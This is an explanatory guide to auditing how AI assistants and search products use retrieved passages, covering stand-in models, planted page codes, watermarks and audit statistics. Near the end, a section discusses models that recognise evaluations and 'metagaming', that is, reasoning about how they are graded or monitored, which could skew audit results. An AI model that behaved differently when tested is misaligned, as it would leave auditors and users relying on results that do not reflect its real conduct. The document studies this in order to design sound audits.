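How closely a stand-in must match the closed model depends on the purpose. An 80% match may be enough to estimate which kinds of document influence a product's answers, but one explanation in five would be wrong, which is too many for a dispute about a single answer. There, the auditor should remove passages from the closed model's own prompt, which is practical for one answer. A stand-in makes more sense for thousands of answers, for methods that score a fixed text under many subsets of the passages, or for suggesting which passages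 to test on the closed model.

### When the closed model returns only text

Without log-probabilities, the auditor can still record whether each removal changes the answer in both models. Simple agreement between these records would overstate how similar the models are, because most removals don't change the answer. If removals change the answer 20% of the time in each model, two unrelated models would agree on 68% of removals by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so observed agreement of 84% gives a kappa of (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

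Comparing text also misses effects on nearly certain answers. GPT-4.1's log-odds on BoolQ sometimes exceed 30, and if removing a sentence lowered them to 20, every sampled answer would stay the same. A text comparison therefore validates the stand-in only for removals that change what the user sees, which is often enough for an audit.

The auditor can get more from each request by using the stand-in to choose which passages to remove. For each question, the auditor would run the closed model with all the passages, without the passage the stand-in ranks highest, without a random other passage, and with no passages. At ten runs each, this takes 40 requests. If removing the top-ranked passage changes the answer on 45% of questions and removing the random one changes it on 10%, the stand-in's ranking helps predict which passages affect the closed model's answers. The test should also include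 questions where the stand-in predicts no effect, so that the auditor can find influential passages the stand-in misses.

Rezaee and colleagues ran a similar test on their text-only interpreter and included a random baseline. On Llama-3.1-8B, sentences picked at random scored −0.244, well below the interpreter's 0.108. Both targets were open models that they treated as closed. For GPT-4o mini, they only compared the method's choices with those of other language models, so the target's own response again went unmeasured.

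Their results also show how much text-only validation depends on the scoring. After they removed the chosen sentences, Llama's new text still had an average entailment score of 0.512 for the original statement, and they note that models can write plausible text from memory. For short factual answers, an auditor can avoid this ambiguity by checking whether the new answer still contains the original date, name or number.

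Questions that the closed model can answer from memory can't be used to validate a stand-in this way, because good and bad rankings will look equally accurate. The auditor can identify these questions from the run with no passages, and should report their number instead of counting them as agreement.

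## How can a search product be tested when the auditor cannot set the context?

Most tests of context use require the auditor to choose what the model receives, but a search assistant such as ChatGPT or Perplexity chooses that itself. It turns the user's question into search queries and gets back a list of pages with short extracts, called snippets. It may open some of the pages, then writes an answer that cites a few of them. The auditor writes the question and sees the answer, the citations and sometimes a log of the searches.

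A wrong answer can therefore have several causes. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) told GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. The model ran one search, got 18 results, opened none, answered yes and cited an outdated article on PayPal's own site. Enrique Lores had become CEO on 1 March. The search may have returned no current page, or returned one that the model didn't open. The model may have taken Chriss's name from an old snippet, or it may have recalled the name from training and added the citation afterwards.

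Repeating a question may not help, because the retrieved pages change between runs. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, read the data that ChatGPT's website sends to the browser, which includes pages the assistant retrieved but didn't cite. With GPT-5.5 Instant, a run found about 23 main pages on average and cited six or seven. Over 20 runs of the same question, 44.5% of the pages turned up only once. If an auditor rewords a question and the answer changes, the cause may be a different set of pages.

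### Switching search off

If a product allows it, the auditor can ask the same questions with search on and off. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues did this in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), as part of a two-week test of six chatbots in February 2026. They wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC articles published the same day. In the on-and-off comparison, accuracy was 89–97% with search and 51–61% without it.

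Without search, the models still did far better than the 20% expected from guessing among five options, probably because they could rule out implausible ones, as on NeoQA's news quizzes. Open questions make this harder. Without search, Luna was right on 24 of the 103 open questions it answered about facts that had changed after its training. When it only had to judge whether a claim was accurate, it was right 55.7% of the time without search, not much better than a coin toss, and 97.5% of the time with search.

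Turning search on doesn't guarantee that the model searches. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental health questions, GPT-5.4 mini had access to web search but used it in only 50.3% of 380 requests. The answers it gave without searching averaged over 1,300 characters and had no citations. Perplexity's Sonar model always searches, so an auditor can't compare its answers with and without search.

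The auditor should check the log to confirm that the model searched before counting an answer as search-based. It is better to report the runs with and without a search than to drop those without one, because a model may skip searching on questions that are easy for it, and dropping those runs could skew the results toward harder questions.

### Publishing a page with a code in it

An auditor who runs a website can test whether an assistant uses a particular page. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, put random codes in pages on two sites they controlled, then gave search services a page's address and asked for its codes. A model can't remember or guess such a code, so an answer that contains it must draw on the page's text. Each address also carried a tag for the service under test. They needed the tag because xAI's requests looked like those of an ordinary browser.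 The server's log and the answer together narrow down what happened:

| Server logs a request | Code appears in the answer | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | The service fetched the page and the model received that part of it |
| Yes | No | The service discarded the text before the model saw it, or the model left it out |
| No | Yes | The service used a copy it had stored earlier |
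| No | No | The service never fetched the page, or relied on an old copy or a stored error |

The case in the second row is common enough that a server log is poor evidence that the model used a page. OpenAI's service downloaded Markdown, XML, CSV and Word files and then rejected them as unsupported. xAI's downloaded whole pages but passed on only the first half megabyte. OpenAI's, xAI's and Anthropic's services all failed to return text that a page loads with JavaScript. An auditor should therefore use short, plain HTML pages to avoid mistaking a formatting problem for a model's failure to use the retrieved text.

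Stored copies are a worse problem for anyone who wants to edit a page and ask again. OpenAI's service reused a page for about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated answers for a day or more. All three shared stored pages between customers, so opening a new account doesn't clear them. Even after OpenAI's service fetched an updated page, about 60% of the follow-up answers were still out of date.

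Suppose a shop cuts its return period from thirty days to fourteen, updates its policy page and asks an assistant about it an hour later. If the assistant answers thirty, it may have relied on memory or read an old copy of the page. Publishing each version at a new address avoids this ambiguity. The shop can also put a new code beside the return period and ask for both. If the assistant gives the new code and the old period, the new page reached the model, but the model took the period from memory or another page. Asking for the code may make the model read more carefully, so some runs should ask only about the period.

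Giving the assistant a page's address also skips the search. To test the search as well, an auditor can withhold the address and ask about an invented name that appears only on that page. A search engine has to index the page first, and the assistant may then answer from the search snippet without contacting the auditor's server. The auditor can detect this by putting one invented fact in the page's opening line and another far down. If the assistant can supply only the first, it probably received only the snippet. The facts should be harmless, because a shared copy of the page could be used to answer a stranger's question.

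### Uploading or pasting the document

Many assistants let users upload files, so the auditor can create a small collection and edit or delete its contents. Codes placed at several depths in a file can confirm that the assistant read it, as they do for a web page. The auditor should also ask the same questions from a second account without the file, since a correct answer there must have come from somewhere else.

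Testing with an uploaded file has limits. The product may place the whole file in the prompt if it is short, in which case the test doesn't measure retrieval. The answer may also come from a web search or an earlier conversation instead of the file. And an assistant that uses uploaded files well may still use search results poorly.

Pasting a page's text into the question removes the search step, so it is a good way to locate a failure. Walters and colleagues tried this on three open models, using claims that an athlete still played for a former club. The table shows how many times each model wrongly accepted such a claim.

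| Model | Had to find the page among ten search results | Got the page in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma had no trouble using the page. In all 14 failures, it hadn't opened any page. Qwen still failed half as often when given the page with the answer, so some of its failures came from how it used the evidence. An auditor can run the same comparison on a live assistant by pasting in the page it should have found, preferably with search off.

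Controlled accounts can also help test whether a provider later trains on customers' documents. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, describe an auditor who uploads documents, asks questions about them and rates the answers. Some documents contain a rare marker, and for those the auditor gives high ratings to answers in a distinctive style, such as a particular run of emojis. Later, the auditor gives the model new documents with and without the marker and compares how likely it is to use that style. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz tested this on their own training runs, not on a commercial service.

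### What audits of live products have measured

The early audits tested whether citations support the text. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, sent 1,450 queries to each of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat and had people judge the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

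*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong et al., 2026) is the largest recent audit of this kind. It collected 112,000 answers to real Stack Exchange questions from ten search models at five providers, and used GPT-4o mini to compare 761,495 citing sentences with the pages they cited. Of these sentences, 30.6% misrepresented the source, and the rate ranged from 12.3% for a Claude Haiku model to 44.9% for the worst model. These figures don't show that citations have got worse since 2023, because the questions, the judge and the definition of failure all differ.

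Seo and colleagues tried to download the cited pages themselves and could get only 58.3% of them. The text they downloaded may also differ from what the model received, given how much the services trim and store pages. They called a sentence fabricated when it had no basis in the cited page, but some of those sentences may have come from another page in the same search.

In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for pages that a model visited but didn't cite, by comparing search logs with the citations in about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. The median Sonar answer had ten pages in its log and cited five. Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of its answers. GPT-4o appeared to cite every page it visited, but probably only because OpenAI trimmed the logs, since 7% of its citations pointed to pages that weren't in them.

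Strauss and colleagues treat every logged page as one the model consumed. That is hard to accept now, because in the live part of the study by Walters and colleagues, Luna opened no page in 53.6% of its search runs and so received at most the snippets. A logged page that the answer doesn't cite may be an uncredited source, or it may have made no difference to the answer.

Walters and colleagues come closer to measuring use, because they chose facts that had changed. Pooled across seven model configurations working from the same saved search results, answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page and 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. The models chose when to open a page, so the questions in the two groups may differ in difficulty. Some outdated answers may also have come from the search results, since at least one snippet still contained the former club for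 33 of 47 sports facts.

Suzgun and colleagues attribute over 70% of errors to retrieval and report that models nearly always extract the right answer once they have the right source. Results on changed facts are less reassuring, perhaps because a model can fall back on an older answer, which it doesn't have for that morning's news.

| Audit | What it compared | What it measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
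| Liu and colleagues | Sentences and cited pages, judged by people | Support |
| Seo and colleagues | Sentences and cited pages, judged by a model | Support, and whether the type of source suited the question |
| Strauss and colleagues | Logged pages and cited pages | Credit, but neither support nor use |
| Jiang and colleagues | Retrieved pages and cited pages | Which pages get cited, but neither support nor use |
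| Suzgun and colleagues | Accuracy with and without search | Use of search as a whole |
| Walters and colleagues | Old and new values, cited pages and pages opened | Support, with indirect evidence of use |
| Chen and colleagues | Codes in answers and requests to the server | Whether a page's text reached the answer |

Most of these audits used APIs, which can behave quite differently from the same company's app. Jiang and colleagues ran each question 20 times through OpenAI's API and also collected Google's results. Together, these contained 26.2% of the pages and 48.7% of the websites that ChatGPT cited with GPT-5.5 Instant. In *Sources of Truth*, GPT-5.4 mini cited 21 websites in English through the API, while ChatGPT cited 641. The search tool matters even when the model is the same. Luna skipped opening pages in 53.6% of runs with OpenAI's search but in 9.9% with the tool that Walters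 and colleagues built.

### Testing whether a system draws on a collection

A publisher may care less about one answer than about whether a product uses its archive at all. Testing for this is called dataset inference. Correct answers about facts from the archive are weak evidence, because other sites often report the same facts. *Ward* (Jovanović, Staab and colleagues, 2024) marks the archive's wording instead.

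The owner has a language model rewrite each document with a watermark. At every token, a secret key and the neighbouring tokens divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the rewriting model slightly favours the green ones. Readers don't notice, but an assistant that borrows phrases from the document will also borrow some of the extra green tokens. If a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green, and $G$ of the $T$ tokens in the assistant's answers are green, the test statistic is

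$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.25 and 26.5% of the tokens in the answers are green. One answer of 400 tokens has 106 green tokens, compared with 100 expected by chance, so $z$ is 0.7, too small to distinguish from chance. A hundred such answers have 10,600 green tokens, compared with 10,000 expected, so $z$ is 6.9. Jovanović and colleagues require a $z$ of at least 4, which chance alone would produce about once in 30,000 tests. They count repeated phrases only once because repeats aren't independent evidence.

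A watermark test was run on GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, using 200 watermarked documents about invented events. In the harder version, the collection held four articles by different authors on each event. The test detected the watermarked documents in every run where they were present and never when they were absent. A simpler method that asked about facts worked perfectly when each fact appeared in one article, but was unreliable when several articles shared it. The watermark can distinguish the owner's copy because the other articles word the same facts differently.

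A positive result is evidence of use, since the owner's wording has affected the answers. But it applies to the collection as a whole, and a model could remember a fact from training and still take its wording from a retrieved document. The owner also has to rule out other ways the watermark could have reached the answers. Jovanović and colleagues found that questions written from the marked versions greatly increased false positives, so the owner should write them from the originals. If the marked documents have been public for a long time, a model may have been trained on them, or other sites may have copied them.

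*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of such methods, reports that Ward begins to give false positives when a system holds only 20% of the marked documents. These results are false only if the test is meant to show that the system holds the entire set, and an owner who wants to know whether it uses any of the documents would consider them correct.

Heavy rewriting can erase a pattern in the wording, so *Who Stole Your Data?* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) also plants distinctive knowledge in the documents. *SentinelRAG* (2026) uses only invented entries, such as a made-up parameter in a collection of computer code, and got statistically significant results on all six kinds of collection it tested. Invented entries survive paraphrasing better than wording patterns do, but real users might come across the false statements.

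A negative result is much weaker evidence. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) studied a different kind of watermark, which a provider adds to its model's own output. A published test detected this kind of watermark in a local model but never in Claude, across ten initial configurations, although Anthropic states that Claude's text is watermarked. A publisher could have the same problem with a test that has worked only in the laboratory. Before drawing conclusions from a negative result, the publisher should build a small retrieval system on the same hosted model, load the marked documents, and check that the test detects them there.

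## How is an audit designed so that its result can be trusted?

After choosing a test, an auditor must decide which questions to ask, how many to ask and what counts as a failure. Each choice can change the result. This section follows one invented audit from start to finish. The employer and the results are also invented, but figures credited to named papers are real.

A large British employer uses a hosted assistant to answer staff questions from its policy documents. The service returns only text. The employer has shared the assistant's instructions and lets the auditor set the passages the assistant receives.

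### The claim and the questions

The employer changes its policies often and wants to know whether the assistant's answers will keep up. The auditor turns this question into a claim that a test could prove wrong: when the passages state a new value, the assistant gives the old one on at most 5% of questions. The employer sets the 5% limit before anyone has seen a result.

Some policies repeat the law. Full-time staff in Britain are entitled to 28 days' paid holiday, so a model may give that figure without a document, but it could only guess the employer's spending limit for team lunches. To sort the questions, the auditor asks each one ten times with no passages, under instructions that permit outside knowledge. A question is "known" if at least eight answers match the document and "unknown" if none do. The auditor leaves out the rest and must say so in the final report. The sorting is imperfect,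 since a question that the model gets right one time in ten has a 35% chance of being labelled unknown.

An audit needs to report results separately for known and unknown questions because memory matters far more for the known ones. Abbas and colleagues found rates of 13.2% for claims that Qwen2.5-7B knew and 2.9% for the others. At those rates, the model would pass a 5% limit on a test set in which it knew 10% of the answers (3.9% overall) but fail on one in which it knew 80% (11.1% overall).

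### Conditions fixed in advance

The auditor runs 300 known and 300 unknown questions under these conditions:

| Passages | Runs per question | What the runs measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2 | How much answers vary when nothing changes |
| Every copy of the value changed to a plausible false one | 2 | Which value the assistant reports |
| Same value, different wording | 1 | Whether editing alone changes the answer |

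The audit takes 3,000 requests, plus those used to sort the questions. For the holiday policy, the false value is 30 days rather than 20, because 20 would be below the legal minimum and the model might reject it for that reason.

Before the first scored run, the auditor writes down the questions, false values, instructions, scoring rule and main comparison, and states that the first edited run will supply the main result. Otherwise, the auditor could try several reasonable set-ups and report the one that gives the preferred answer. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) cites a study of research that used language models to label data. In that study, choosing the model and prompt dishonestly could reverse the direction of 68% of statistically significant effects. Khan and Bhuyan similarly fixed their main outcome and the comparisons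 they would correct for before they ran the scoring program.

The auditor also has to show that the test can detect a failure. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, borrows two checks from laboratory measurement. The first compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. The second uses known doses. Kaplan trained models on medical advice, varied the share that was harmful, and checked that the measurement rose with that share.

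To check the scoring, the auditor can tell the assistant to ignore the passages and answer from its own knowledge, then mix 20 of the answers that gave the original value with 180 that clearly followed edited passages. The score should be 10%. If it isn't, the scoring is wrong.

Kaplan also found that a model's reasoning setting can hide a change in its behaviour. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-9B behaved no worse after training on advice that was three-quarters harmful than after training on correct advice, but with reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan measured traits such as self-interest, but reliance on retrieved passages could plausibly depend on the reasoning setting too. The auditor should therefore test with the product's own reasoning setting and state it in the report.

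### How many questions are enough

The number of questions needed is roughly $n = z^2 p(1-p)/h^2$, where $p$ is the expected rate, $h$ is the acceptable error in either direction and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the auditor expects a rate of about 8% and wants to know it to within 3 percentage points, $n$ is 314, so 300 known questions is a sensible number.

The results of the first edited run are as follows:

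| Group | Questions | Gave the original value | Gave the edited value | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | 300 | 24 | 246 | 30 |
| Unknown | 300 | 0 | 300 | 0 |

For a small rate, the Wilson interval is a good choice. If $\hat p$ is the observed rate, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

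Abbas and colleagues used it for Qwen2.5-7B, where 35 parametric cases out of 426 gave a rate of 8.2% and an interval of 6.0% to 11.2%. In the invented audit, 24 cases out of 300 give a rate of 8.0% and an interval of 5.4% to 11.6%. This whole interval is above 5%, so the claim fails for known questions.

The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, relies on a normal approximation that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against with fewer than a few hundred items. With no failures on the 300 unknown questions, it gives an interval from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that the assistant never fails on such questions.

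A clean result is better read as an upper bound on the true failure rate, the highest rate at which seeing no failures would not be surprising. If the rate is $r$, the chance of no failures in 300 independent questions is $(1-r)^{300}$. This equals 5% when $r$ is about 1%, so the auditor can report an upper bound of 1%. For $n$ questions with no failures, the bound is about $3/n$. A single failure in the 300 would have raised the bound to 1.6%.

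Even a good assistant can fail to meet this bound. One with a true failure rate of 0.5% would get through 300 questions without a failure only 22% of the time. An employer that insists on a bound of 1% should therefore pay for more than 300 questions, or accept that a good assistant will probably not meet it.

### Comparing two set-ups on the same questions

Because of the failure on known questions, the employer adds an instruction to treat the passages as correct. The auditor repeats the edited run, and the number of answers with the original value falls from 24 to 14. Twelve questions fail only under the old instructions, two fail only under the new ones, and twelve fail under both.

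The auditor should compare the set-ups question by question. For each question, let $d_i$ be 1 if it failed only under the old instructions, −1 if it failed only under the new ones, and 0 otherwise. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in the average difference $\bar d$, as

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}$$

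The average difference is 10/300, or 3.3 points, and the standard error is 1.2 points. The 95% interval is 0.9 to 5.8 points, which is evidence of an improvement. If the auditor had treated the runs as two unrelated sets of questions, the interval would have been −0.6 to 7.2 points, and the improvement could have been chance. Pairing helps because some questions are hard under both sets of instructions, and comparing the two results for each question removes that variation in difficulty.

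The employer may then want to know which of its ten policy areas improved. If none did and the tests are independent, testing each area at the usual 5% level gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Khan and Bhuyan used the Holm correction to limit this risk when they compared three agents with a base model on each dataset. The correction adjusts each test's p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on.

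### Repeated runs and answers with several claims

The auditor ran the edited passages twice under the original instructions. The first run had 24 failures and the second had 23, but only 19 questions failed both times. The failure rate barely changed, even though some of the failed questions did. If the employer asks whether the assistant gets the holiday question wrong, one run isn't enough to tell, and the auditor should ask that question perhaps 20 more times.

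Judge models have the same problem. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) had a judge model score a fixed set of answers twice. The total moved by about one point, but the outcome changed for 21.2% of the prompts.

The unedited runs give the background rate for anything else the auditor counts. Khan and Bhuyan found that four words they intended to plant in a passage appeared in 60–74% of new answers even when they had planted nothing, because the model repeated its earlier wording. They also checked all 10,720 records for which the design meant the background rate should have been zero, and found six exceptions.

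Repeated runs don't count as extra questions. Suppose the auditor runs each of 300 known questions ten times, and every question either always fails or never does. The 3,000 answers then contain no more information about the overall failure rate than one answer per question. Treating all 3,000 as independent would make the standard error about 3.2 times too small. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, reports that errors of this size occur in real evaluations.

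Several claims in one answer cause a similar difficulty. Suppose that 100 long answers contain three claims each, and that in eight of them all three claims keep the original value. That is again 24 failures out of 300, but they came from only eight answers. A clustered standard error, which *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* also covers, accounts for this by adding up the failures within each answer first. With $n$ claims in total, it is approximately

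$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2}$$

Here $D_c$ is the number of failures in answer $c$ minus the number expected at the overall rate. In this example, $D_c$ is 2.76 for the eight answers that failed and −0.24 for the other 92. The ordinary standard error is 1.6 points, and the clustered standard error is 2.7 points, the same as for 100 independent claims.

Khan and Bhuyan had up to seven claims per question, so they resampled whole questions. They drew questions at random with replacement, recalculated the result, repeated this 2,000 times, and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This method is easy to program, but it needs enough questions. In one version of their test, three of the datasets had only 13 to 43 usable questions each, and they did not consider the intervals reliable. Resampling is also useless when there are no failures, because every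 new sample has none either.

The same reasoning applies to documents. If the 300 unknown questions came from 60 policies, and the questions about each policy tended to succeed or fail together, the upper bound could be nearly 5% instead of 1%. The auditor should therefore spread the questions over as many policies as possible.

### Errors that can change the result

Collecting more questions narrows the interval but doesn't correct a mistake in the method. The worst mistake is probably an incomplete edit, as when Abbas and colleagues left the original values in passage titles. In the holiday policy, the auditor might change "28 days" to "30 days" but miss "5.6 weeks", or a sentence that says staff get 20 days plus eight bank holidays. If 10 of the 24 failures came from passages like this, the true rate would be 4.7%, just under the employer's limit. Searching for the original number won't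 catch every case, so a better check is to give the edited passages to someone who doesn't know the original value and ask them to work it out.

The way unclear answers are counted can also change the result. In the audit, 30 known questions produced answers that gave both the passage's value and the remembered one, or neither. Leaving these out would raise the memory-answer rate from 8.0% to 8.9%, and counting them all as answers from memory would raise it to 18%. The auditor should report the number of unclear answers and read them, because a refusal and an answer that gives both values call for different remedies. The auditor must also write down, before scoring starts, how to score answers that report the passage's value but object to it.

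Formatting rules can remove even more data. Khan and Bhuyan's base model answered 414 of 500 questions from the RAGTruth dataset, but they dropped every answer with a sentence that broke the citation format, which left 291. The remaining questions may be easier than the ones removed.

Scoring by matching text is quick and repeatable, but it makes silly mistakes. The program that Abbas and colleagues used could take "000" from "4,000", and it could replace a date before 1600 with an impossible one. These faults, along with numbers matched inside longer ones, affected 25 decided claims on Qwen2.5-7B. Removing them changed the rate only from 8.2% to 8.0%. Matching might be less reliable for policy answers, since "six weeks" and "30 days" can mean the same thing. In the invented audit, a program scores answers that contain exactly one of the two values in figures. Two people read the rest without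 knowing which passages the assistant received.

A judge model can handle different wordings, but its errors can swamp a small rate. Suppose the judge flags 90% of real failures (its true positive rate, TPR) and wrongly flags 5% of good answers (its false positive rate, FPR). If the true failure rate is $R$, the judge will report

$$R_J = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})R$$

A true rate of 8% would appear as 11.8%, and a perfect assistant would appear to fail 5% of the time. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for this by estimating the judge's error rates on a set of answers that people have labelled. To certify that the true rate is below a limit $\alpha$, with at most a 5% chance of passing a system that is at the limit, they require the judge's rate to be below

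$$\alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J} + \alpha^2\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1} + (1-\alpha)^2\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}}$$

where $\alpha' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\alpha$, the judge scores $n_J$ answers, and people have labelled $n_1$ failures and $n_0$ good answers.

With a limit of 5%, 300 judged answers, and human labels for 40 failures and 160 good answers, the threshold is 5.4%. Even a perfect assistant would pass only about two-thirds of the time. Judging 10,000 answers would raise the threshold only to 6.5%, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about the judge. At that point, extra human labels would help more than extra judged answers. Those labels should be for the audited assistant's own answers, because a judge's error rates on one system don't generally carry over to another, as *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026)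 concludes.

The model may also have seen the test questions in training. Search-R1, one of the agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested, had trained on part of Natural Questions, so they added three datasets that none of the agents had trained on. The employer's questions are new, but some of its policies may be on a public website. Sorting the questions by whether the model can answer them unaided identifies most of those affected by earlier training. The auditor has to repeat this before each later audit, since a newer model may have learned more of the answers. Reserving some unused questions for later audits would also help.

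### Does the model recognise the test?

The audit assumes that the assistant treats test questions the same way as questions from staff, which is getting harder to assume. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

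The 8.0% could be too low if the model takes the task for a reading test and follows the passages more closely than it would for staff, or too high if it notices a planted error and gives the original value instead. There is no reason to expect these two effects to cancel out.

To check whether models recognized that they were being tested, Kaplan compared the questions that looked most like tests with the others and found no sign that the results differed. The models were small and open, and Kaplan doesn't rule the problem out. The auditor can run the same check by having people rate how artificial each edited prompt looks, then comparing failure rates. Suppose 13 of the 150 most artificial-looking prompts fail, and 11 of the other 150. The difference is 1.3 points, but its 95% interval runs from about −5 to 7 points, so the check would detect only a large effect.

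A stronger check uses policies that the employer has changed since the model was trained, so the auditor doesn't need to edit any passages. Suppose the model still gives the old value for 40 of these policies when it has no retrieved passages, and the assistant gives the old value for three of the 40 even when its passages contain the new policy. That is 7.5%, close to the 8.0% from edited passages, although the interval is 2.6% to 19.9%. The auditor can also take the wording of questions from staff logs and mix test questions with ordinary ones.

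Checking the answers for remarks about a test or a suspicious document is worthwhile, but a lack of such remarks is only weak evidence that the model noticed neither. OpenAI's measure of "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, counts only what the model writes in its reasoning. An outside auditor often can't see that reasoning, and a model might recognise a test without writing anything about it.

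### How to word the findings

Xia limits the conclusions of a comparison between conditions to how scores change when the evidence changes, and doesn't claim to identify the computation behind an individual answer. That is a good rule for an audit with text output only. The invented audit could report:

> We gave the assistant passages in which we had changed one value. It still gave the original value on 24 of 300 questions that it could answer without passages (8.0%, 95% interval 5.4% to 11.6%). Another 30 answers were unclear. On 300 questions that it could not answer without passages, it never gave the original value, so the rate for similar questions is probably below 1%. These results apply to the instructions, reasoning setting and model version we tested in November 2026.

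The share of the assistant's ordinary answers that come from memory may differ from 8%, because some of the 24 answers may reflect a decision to reject the edit, and staff may ask a different mix of questions. If a quarter of their questions were of the known kind, the same results would imply an overall rate of about 2%.

If the service also returned log-probabilities, the auditor could add a finding about what the passages contributed:

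> With reasoning off and no passages, the model gave the documented value a probability below 0.01 on 240 of 300 questions. With the passages, that probability rose above 0.9 on 231 of the 240. The model needed information from the passages for those 231 answers. We draw no conclusion about where the other 69 answers came from.

With access to the model's weights, which the employer would have if it ran an open model itself, the auditor could report on components:

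Disabling 50 attention heads that copy text from the passages reduced the share of answers that gave the edited value from 90% to 12%, while disabling 50 randomly chosen heads reduced it only to 88%. In this model, most of these answers therefore depended on the copying heads.

The last finding covers edited values that the model could have got only from the passages. It would not show that the same heads supplied "28 days" when the original policy matched the model's memory, or that a different hosted model works the same way.
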